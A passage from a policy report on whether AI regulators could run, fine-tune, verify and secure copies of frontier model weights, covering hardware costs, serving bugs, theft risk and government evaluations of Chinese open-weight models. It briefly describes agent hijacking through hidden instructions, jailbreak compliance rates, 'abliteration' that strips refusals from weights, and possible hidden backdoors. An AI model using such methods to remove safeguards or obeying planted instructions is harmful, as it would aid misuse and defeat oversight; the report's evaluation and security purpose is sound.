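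### Which uses each body could staff

The table sets the figures side by side.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66m (June 2026, AI Security Institute); a further £120m over an unstated period (October 2026, HM Treasury) | $10m (November 2026, ABC News); about $15m with a loan (July 2026, Transformer) | €46.5m, period not stated (autumn 2025, Transformer) |
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025, Transformer) | No public total; at most about 80, inferred from a ratio of July 2026 | About 145 (August 2026, Dagens PS) |
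| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026, AI Security Institute) | No public figure | No exact figure; most of a safety unit of about 40 (June 2026, Pisonero Hernández) |
| Computing power | Priority access to over £1.5bn of shared machines (June 2026, AI Security Institute) | No public figure | No public figure |
| Interpretability or fine-tuning teams | Lists research on alignment, control and safeguards, but names no such team (June 2026, AI Security Institute) | No public description; a former OpenAI alignment lead heads AI safety (July 2026, Transformer) | No public description; emphasises cybersecurity backgrounds (June 2026, Pisonero Hernández) |

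All three bodies could run a model that a developer hosts for them, although the AI Office would rely partly on contractors for the tests. UK AISI could realistically run a large model on its own machines. Whether the other two could run one themselves depends on what computing power they can rent or borrow.

UK AISI also has enough engineers and processors to fine-tune models regularly. CAISI very likely has staff who know how, but with $15 million a year it would have to choose carefully which models to fine-tune. The AI Office could fine-tune models through a provider's interface with only a few capable engineers, but published figures don't show whether it has them.

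Reading activations and editing a model's internals depend less on total headcount, because a handful of specialists can complete a study of one model. Repeating the work for every important release takes many more. If one study occupies five specialists for three months, ten releases a year would need 12 or 13 specialists working full time. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's technical staff but nearly a third of the AI Office's safety unit. UK AISI could plausibly sustain such a team. CAISI might manage an occasional study, but its public figures are too sparse to tell. The AI Office would probably need outside experts even for its first study.

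## What it takes to run frontier weights outside the developer

Even a public body with CAISI's budget could afford the hardware for some uses of its own copy of a frontier model. It would be harder to make the copy behave as the original does at the developer and to protect it from theft.

### Memory

Developers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so hardware estimates have to start from an open-weight model. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, or weights, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026). Gerke's *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* reports that about 49 billion of them are active and that Mistral planned to publish the weights from the end of October 2026. Only some weights are active because the model uses a design called mixture of experts,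 which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The active weights determine how much arithmetic a token takes, but all one trillion must sit in memory because the next token may need any of them.

At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill 1,000 GB. A common type of server has eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 128 GB for the transcripts the model is working on. For each token so far, the software stores some intermediate numbers from every layer to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer, this takes about 0.12 MB per token, or 25 GB for a transcript of 200,000 tokens. The server could therefore handle at most five such transcripts at once. "One trillion" is a rounded figure, and if the exact count were 1.05 trillion, the remaining 78 GB would be enough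 for only three.

Many developers store weights at two bytes each, which takes twice as much memory as one byte each. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, Mistral's previous large model, which has 675 billion weights, fits on one server at one byte per weight but needs several at two. Engineers can also round each weight to four bits, or half a byte. This rounding, called quantization, can reduce accuracy. The four-bit version of Mistral's previous large model did worse on inputs of more than about 64,000 tokens, and a long hacking test can easily exceed that.

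Ordinary fine-tuning needs far more memory because the software stores several numbers for every weight it trains. A common setup uses a two-byte copy of the weight for the calculations, a two-byte gradient, a more precise four-byte copy that can register very small changes, and two four-byte running averages that set the size of each step. That is 16 bytes per weight, or 16 TB for the whole model. Holding this much takes 114 chips, which in practice means 15 servers with fast links between them. At 1.05 trillion weights, the total would be 16.8 TB, which would nearly fill those servers' 120 chips before counting any activations.

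Adapter methods avoid most of this memory use by leaving the original weights frozen. In the best-known one, LoRA, a layer that used to compute Wx now computes Wx + BAx. A and B are thin tables of new weights, the only ones that training changes. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million weights. An A with 16 rows and a B with 16 columns hold 256,000 between them, or 0.4% as many. At the same proportion, an adapter for the whole model would have 4 billion weights and take up 64 GB at 16 bytes per weight. The frozen weights still take up 1,000 GB. The total just fits on one server, but it leaves so little room for activations that two would be more realistic.

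| Use of a trillion-weight model | Bytes per weight | Memory before working space | Servers with eight 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it, rounded to four bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1 |
| Running it at one byte | 1 | 1 TB | 1, with little room for long transcripts |
| Running it at two bytes | 2 | 2 TB | 2 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 1, plus 16 for each adapter weight | 1.06 TB | 2 in practice |
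| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 16 TB | 15 |

Reading activations takes hardly any more chips than running the model, but storing them can take a lot of disk space. If each of 60 layers outputs 8,000 two-byte numbers, saving them all takes about 1 MB per token. A million tokens produce roughly as much data as the weights. Researchers usually save only a few layers, so they need some idea of which ones are likely to be useful.

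A leading closed model may be several times larger. Anthropic splits its models across "tens of chips or more", according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A model with five trillion weights would need five of these servers to run at one byte per weight, and 71 for full fine-tuning.

### The cost of a long test series

Suppose a regulator wants to test how well the trillion-weight model can hack as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The test has 100 tasks, and the agent attempts each one 20 times because its success varies, which makes 2,000 runs. Each run has 100 steps, and at each step the model writes 1,000 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens of results. Each transcript therefore grows to 200,000 tokens, and the model writes 200 million tokens across all the runs.

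One server has room for about four runs at a time. If the model writes 50 tokens per second in each, the series takes a million seconds, or nearly 12 days. A second server adds 1,128 GB, all of it available for transcripts, so about 40 runs fit at once. Each run might slow to 20 tokens per second, but the combined speed would rise from 200 tokens per second to 800, and the series would finish in under three days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the series would cost about $6,700 on one server and $3,300 on two. The speeds are rough guesses, and a real series would lose more time to slow commands and failed runs. Still, a tester who rents less memory may end up paying more.

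The estimate assumes that the software saves the numbers it computes for each transcript between steps. Otherwise the model would have to reprocess the growing transcript at every step, which adds up to 20 billion tokens over the series. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, or roughly 10¹¹ operations. A server that sustains 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second would need another week for the reprocessing alone. Getting this one setting wrong could therefore more than double the bill on two servers.

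Testing through the developer's interface would probably be cheaper. Gerke gives Mistral's price as slightly more than €2 per million tokens written, so the 200 million tokens would cost a little over €400. Charges for the text the model reads could easily exceed that. A developer can charge so little because it runs many customers' requests on its machines at once. A regulator that took custody of the weights would therefore be paying extra for privacy and control.

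The extra cost is still modest. Renting two servers all year would cost about $420,000, less than 3% of CAISI's $15 million budget. Fifteen servers would cost about $3.2 million for a year, a fifth of the budget, so CAISI would have to rent them only for particular fine-tuning projects. Longer tests would cost proportionally more, but a series with ten times as many tokens would still cost only about $33,000 on two servers, less than a specialist's salary.

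### What the weights file leaves out

To produce text from the weights, a public body also needs inference code, the program that carries out the model's calculations. Much of this code's speed comes from routines written for one type of chip. The public body also needs the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens the model was trained on, because the model produces nonsense with the wrong one.

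Running a model also requires the right chat format. A language model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, in which special markers show who wrote each part and where the model's turn begins. These formats differ between models, and a model given the wrong one may still write fluent text while losing some of its abilities. Sampling settings also affect the output. Temperature is a number that divides the model's score for each possible next token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. At a low temperature, the software chooses the most likely token more often. Another setting, top-p, makes the software ignore the least likely tokens.

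OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models show that outsiders can have trouble running weights even when the developer wants them to. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is only 60.8 GB and fits on a single chip, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025). But OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* lists three ways existing software could fail. The models require a new chat format called harmony. They can use tools in the middle of their reasoning, so the software must return their earlier reasoning to them after each tool call. And OpenAI published most of the weights only in a new four-bit format, so engineers had to adapt older inference code. To help them, OpenAI released two implementations of its own and checked the one in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Even so, a user complained in Hugging Face's *Errors in chat template compared to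 spec* that the format file in OpenAI's repository did not match its published description.

Mistral's previous model came with less support. The command for running it in vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* has to name Mistral's own tokenizer, configuration format and file format, and the program that interprets tool calls. According to Mistral AI's *mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, the company did not have time to add the model to Transformers, a library that many researchers use, and the model can be hard to deploy efficiently.

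A closed model may have no public software for running it, and the developer's own software may be written for chips that the regulator doesn't have. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and each needs its own optimisations. If a developer served a model only on TPUs, a regulator with Nvidia machines would have to rent TPUs or rewrite the chip-specific code, which could introduce errors. A sensible request would therefore cover the developer's complete serving package, including code, formats, settings and exact software versions. Both the EU regulation and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill leave room for such a request.

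### Serving errors among experts

In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded some of Claude's answers. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another fault, on the TPU servers, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who wrote in English might get a Thai word in the answer.

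The third fault was the hardest to find. Anthropic's TPU software calculated token probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. Its engineers later removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and it came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

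Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company investigated because users complained. Users also complained loudly about its coding tool before it published another postmortem in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A regulator's private copy has no public users to report problems. If the copy were slightly damaged, a dozen testers who had never used the original would probably assume the model was just a little less capable.

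The error can be large. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An engineer ran 4,000 requests on a copy of the model and compared the results with Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls (requests to use an outside program), while the copy produced 218 with the same weights.

The largest problem was that the prompt ended without the marker that opens the model's turn, because vLLM had discarded an unrecognised setting as a security precaution. The model then continued in plain text instead of replying or calling a tool. In other conversations, vLLM turned an empty message into a list, and Moonshot's formatting code inserted that list into the prompt as stray text. vLLM also discarded some usable tool calls because their labels differed slightly from the official pattern.

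After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the article gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 calls were still invalid. Some of those requested tools that were not available in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with a separate program, the Enforcer, which restricts what the model can write. A regulator with only the weights would therefore see these errors, which Moonshot's customers do not. Whether the regulator should copy the Enforcer depends on whether it wants to study the deployed product or the model alone.

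The engineer had help from Moonshot's team, who explained the causes and updated the model's files. A developer under investigation might be less helpful. A regulator that trusted the initial result would have concluded that Kimi K2 was bad at using tools, and probably that it posed little danger as a hacking agent.

Commercial hosts make similar mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* calls the model's performance inconsistent across vendors. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many anomalies in a later version to wrong settings, but reports that differences between Moonshot's own service and others remained widespread. Moonshot competes with those hosts to sell access to Kimi, so it has a commercial reason to stress their faults.

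Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found that gpt-oss-120b's scores differed widely between hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces its results on a mathematics competition that each host's copy took 32 times. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon had 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and gave every user the medium level. Microsoft fixed this within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

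A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) still found gpt-oss hosts scoring 22% on a test of tool use, against 37% for a reference copy it ran itself. Some hosts of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. On hard science questions, the most restrictive scored at most half as much as the reference copy. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, matched the reference. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the overall scores of 15 gpt-oss hosts ranged from 78% to 104% of the reference by November 2026, and ten of them were at 97% or above.

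These cases make faithful serving look somewhat harder than it would be for a regulator. Commercial hosts alter models to save money and increase speed, while a regulator can use slower, more exact settings. Artificial Analysis built its reference copies by following the developers' recipes, so a small organisation can do this when a good recipe exists. But thousands of users had already found faults in the public software, whereas a regulator with the only outside copy of a closed model would have to find the faults itself.

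### How to check a copy

The easiest check is for the regulator and the developer to each compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare the results. A match proves that the transfer did not corrupt the weights, but not that the developer sent the same model its customers use.

Next, the regulator can compare the exact tokens that reach the model in the two set-ups, which the vLLM article calls the ultimate ground truth. This comparison would have revealed both of the formatting errors in Kimi K2. If the developer also provides token probabilities, the regulator can give both copies of the model the same passages and compare the probabilities for every next token. A thousand passages of 500 tokens yield half a million comparisons, which provide far more information than a few hundred answers marked right or wrong. Small differences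 are normal because chips add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, but large or systematic differences point to a fault. This check would miss errors in the last step, where the software picks a token, such as the bug in Anthropic's approximate method.

Testers therefore need to check the model's behaviour too. OpenAI's compatibility test for gpt-oss runs a set of tool-calling tasks several times each. It should produce no invalid requests, and the model should succeed every time on more than 90% of the tasks. OpenAI then recommends running mathematics, science and health benchmarks and comparing the results with published ones. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to the copy and checks whether it calls tools on the same prompts as the official service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains.

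Moonshot's newer set of tests has six parts. The first checks that the copy applies settings such as temperature correctly. The next two, a five-minute test of reading text in pictures and a longer test of visual reasoning, check how the software handles images. The fourth uses mathematics problems with very long answers to expose faults in the stored transcript numbers and damage from quantization, both of which short tests can miss. The last two cover tool calls and complete programming tasks. The whole set took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, or 240 chip-hours. At the price assumed above, that is $720, a small expense compared with the harm of basing a finding on a broken copy.

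The comparison also needs enough repetition to separate a fault from chance. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* uses 500 tool-use tasks three times each, and 250 hard questions and 25 long-document questions ten times each. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval that combines the uncertainty of both copies. As a rough guide, if a model succeeds on 37% of 1,500 independent attempts, the standard error is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,500), or 1.2 percentage points. For the difference between two such copies, the 95% margin is about 3.5 points. A real comparison is somewhat more precise because both copies are tested on the same tasks, but it can still miss a small drop in accuracy.

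Benchmarks are even less informative about rare behaviour. Two copies of a model can have identical average scores even if one gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts and the other never does. A regulator investigating something that rare would have to reproduce the finding on the developer's service, so it would still need the developer to provide access even if it held its own copy of the weights.

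A federal notice seeking companies to run open-weight models for CAISI asked for "accurate and validated inference services", as Hansen reported for MeriTalk. A government body that hires such a company still needs someone who can tell whether the service meets that standard.

### Guarding the copy

For a closed model, the regulator also has to keep the weights from being stolen. The RAND study of weight theft defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers who take easy opportunities, and level 3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should withstand those states' top-priority operations, which RAND envisions having around 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies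 to reach level 5.

A regulator's site should be at least as secure as the developer's, or thieves will target the regulator instead. Even then, the extra copy adds some risk. If the annual chance of theft is 5% at the developer and an independent 2% at the government site, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 6.9%. Each additional government with a copy raises that chance, which is a good reason for regulators to share findings instead of each demanding the weights.

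Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks when outsiders examine a closed model. The first is theft, and the others include accidental exposure, stolen passwords, tampering with the model, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Their study covers companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, but its security principles apply easily to regulators too. Evaluators should have only the access they need, for a limited time, and should plan as if an attacker will get in.

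A site can make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves it each day, because the weights are much larger than the test results. The 200 million tokens from the test series above come to less than 1 GB of text, so with a limit of 1 GB per day, the testers could export every answer within a day. A thief would need almost three years to copy 1 TB of weights under the same limit, compared with a little over two hours over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second. A complete recording of activations can be as large as the weights, so interpretability researchers would have to work inside the site.

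A government site would therefore need its own isolated machines, with no ordinary internet connection and one slow, monitored channel for sending out results. Staff should encrypt the weights on disk, and no single employee should be able to copy them. Staff also need a way to bring in software updates and check them for malicious code. Tests of a model's hacking ability need simulated networks inside the site, since the model cannot use the real internet. The tools the model uses should be isolated from the machines that hold the weights, because a model capable enough to concern a regulator may be able to attack the computers it runs on.

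Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts, which an existing secure server room could probably supply. Fifteen draw around 150 kilowatts before cooling and might need a new room. Governments already protect secrets of this importance at intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories, so an AI regulator could borrow space there more quickly than it could build a site. It would also need staff who can debug a serving system and pass security vetting, and few people can do both. Leaving the weights on the developer's machines avoids most of these requirements.

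When the evaluation ends, the regulator has to destroy the weights, along with backups, adapters and recorded activations. The developer cannot easily verify that everything has been destroyed. The regulator may also have a legitimate reason to keep a copy, for instance if the developer challenges a finding and an independent expert has to repeat the test. A custody order should specify how long the regulator may keep a copy and who will witness its destruction.

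## The government record with openly downloadable models

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and other developers have released the weights of some very capable models, so public bodies have already had the chance to use those weights. CAISI and UK AISI have both published evaluations of such models. They tested the models with questions and tasks, and none of their main findings required fine-tuning a model or reading its activations.

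### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models.

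The security gap was wider. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on login credentials. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

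Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the weights locally, not on DeepSeek's service. A developer's service can filter answers after the model has written them. If CAISI ran the weights without such a filter, the slant in its censorship results came from the model itself, and any company that builds on the weights inherits it. Having a copy of the weights was therefore useful even though nobody had to examine the model's internals.

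Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics (CAISI, 2025). The hacking scores are more mixed. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from V3.1's 36.7%, but both models solved 40% in the other, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. An English-speaking team could easily have missed this, and would have needed Chinese speakers rather than deeper access to catch it. CAISI did not name the model's host in its announcement.

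### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips, using the developer's recommended settings (CAISI, 2026). It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to rule out faults in its copy of the model.

CAISI combined its nine benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and models the chance that model i solves task j as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). CAISI used software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of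 the time.

CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier because its score was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of two months. Much of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark that tests rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two were nearly level in mathematics. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But it estimated V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks.

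The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's finding that the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. It said CAISI likely had a political agenda and noted that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding fairly steady. Access to the weights would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which tasks to count.

The fullest account of CAISI's methods is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did not use APIs from Z.ai or other hosts, and warned that tests through them might give different results, especially for safeguards. It chose the version with one byte per weight because Z.ai seems to serve that version. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results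 on two benchmarks, and found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without the answer format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI can evidently serve a model correctly, which several commercial hosts failed to do, at least when the developer publishes instructions. It finished the assessment 22 days after the model came out.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking. One of its tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI counted refusals on ten of these tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused. It refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, so its safeguards seem to respond more to the wording of a request than to the work involved. None of the public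 hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anyone with the weights can "abliterate" a model, which usually means finding the direction in its activations associated with refusal and editing the weights to suppress it.

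Abliteration would probably have changed little in the hacking tests, because GLM-5.2 already attempted the exploit tasks. But for biology, a regulator would want to know whether the model gives correct and dangerous answers once its refusals are gone, and CAISI's published tests don't address this. Cost is an unlikely reason for the omission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese models, put the cost of stripping safeguards from a later Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars in computing, which CAISI could afford even on its small budget. CAISI may have considered such a test outside the scope of its report, or it may have run one and kept the results private.

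### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and published the results four days before the planned release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two organizations ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, but does not say what the difficulty was. The assessment allows a rough comparison between testing a model with and without its weights.

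The selection still included the most informative tests. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker who kept trying might succeed despite the low average.

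The institutes based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so its confidence interval is wider than the other models'. The same document lists GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, up from 21.4% in CAISI's own earlier assessment, without explaining the change. Differences of a few points between two published scores are therefore not very informative.

### UK AISI's cyber study

The same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 using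 different tasks, which makes the finding more credible.

UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2's result held at all four levels of difficulty, but only eight tasks were at the expert level. For a model that solves about half the tasks, and solves each one either always or never, the standard error on eight tasks is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 18 percentage points. So the study is better evidence about ordinary hacking skills than about the most dangerous ones.

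UK AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model. The institute could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. Fine-tuning might have helped distinguish these explanations. If a little training on long but harmless tasks had got a model past the point where it stalled, the obstacle would probably have been planning.

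UK AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten months for the open-weight models it tested internally in 2025. The change is smaller when compared with its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it used external data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months.

The institute did not use the developers' services to run the open-weight models, and didn't say who hosted them. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and the testers tried again. They made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, and acknowledged that they had probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The tests were cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19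 with V4 Pro.

### The access each finding required

The table gives the least access that would have been enough for each main finding, whatever access the testers had.

| Published finding | Source | Least access required |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American models, most clearly in software and hacking | NIST, September 2025 | Prompting |
| R1-0528 was much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American models | NIST, September 2025 | Prompting |
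| DeepSeek models repeated more misleading Party narratives | NIST, September 2025 | Prompting |
| Kimi K2 Thinking was a modest advance, and more censored in Chinese than in English | CAISI, December 2025 | Prompting |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier | CAISI, May 2026 | Prompting |
| GLM-5.2 attempted exploit tasks and answered many sensitive biology questions | CAISI, July 2026 | Prompting |
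| GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months | UK AISI, July 2026 | Prompting |
| GLM-5.2 was a weaker hacker than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | CAISI, July 2026 | Safeguards removed, on the American models only |
| Kimi K3 was a weaker hacker than the best American models | UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Safeguards removed, on the American models only |
| No published finding | | Fine-tuning |
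| No published finding | | Internals |

The two entries for removed safeguards concern closed models. For those comparisons, the testers used versions of the American models without their usual filters. CAISI could have altered its copy of GLM-5.2 freely, but the only models it reported testing with safeguards disabled were ones whose weights it did not hold.

With the weights, CAISI could keep private tests such as PortBench away from the developer and observe the model without a provider's filters.

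The lack of deeper work is only weak evidence that the institutes could not do it. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to compare Chinese models with American ones and measure their censorship, and prompting works well for both. UK AISI has some of the necessary skills. Its Model Transparency team does research that partly depends on weights, and the institute has run separate training experiments on open models, but it didn't use these methods in its main public comparison of hacking ability.

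Some questions about Chinese models do seem to call for the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a hidden instruction could make a model write insecure code only for certain users, and prompting might never trigger it. With the weights, evaluators could look for the instruction in the model's internals, though they might not find it. Neither institute has published an attempt to do this on these models.

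### The search for a host

In February 2026, NIST published a notice seeking companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI. According to Hansen, NIST wanted vendors that could deploy new models quickly, add capacity at short notice, run reliably and keep none of the data from the tests. Replies were due by 10 March. NIST expected to request quotations by the end of March and possibly award a contract between April and June.

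The notice was market research, so it doesn't prove that a contract followed. CAISI may have been short of engineers as well as machines. By April it was running V4 Pro on cloud chips, which shows that a public body can do this work without owning a data centre. By July it described the servers for GLM-5.2 as its own.

According to Hansen, NIST wanted hosting and inference, and his article mentions neither training nor interpretability. An ordinary inference service gives customers black-box access, or grey-box access at best. A contract for such a service would help CAISI repeat the kind of testing it had already published, but staff who wanted to examine a model's internals would probably need other machines.

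### The halt in publication

In June 2026, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it implemented Trump's executive order on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, attributed the instruction to officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. CAISI kept evaluating models internally. Some officials saw the move as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain influence over testing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's role.

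Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. Budd (2026) supported having security agencies run classified tests under the order, but argued that CAISI's published findings help other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

The halt was only partial, since CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Neither covered censorship. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had stopped publishing censorship findings, which it was directed to produce under the AI Action Plan, and gave the department until 1 September to answer (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's announcement on V4 Pro, made before the halt, also had no censorship findings, so the June instruction may not fully explain their absence.

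By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might do deeper work but publish less of it.

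The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The office had reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

So American agencies have quite possibly stripped, fine-tuned or examined the internals of Chinese models in classified work. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report drew on classified briefings and has a classified annex. It also cites an undated NIST finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. If the finding concerns the model that was Zhipu's newest in September, as the surrounding text suggests, NIST was still evaluating open-weight models after the July reports. But NIST would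 have needed only to prompt the model to reach that finding.

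## The government record with closed models

With closed models, UK AISI and CAISI depend on what developers agree to show them. Pre-release testing is almost as old as the institutes. UK AISI had begun it by February 2024, according to the dated list of posts on its website. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to share access to models and test them jointly. The two published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

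### What closed models can do

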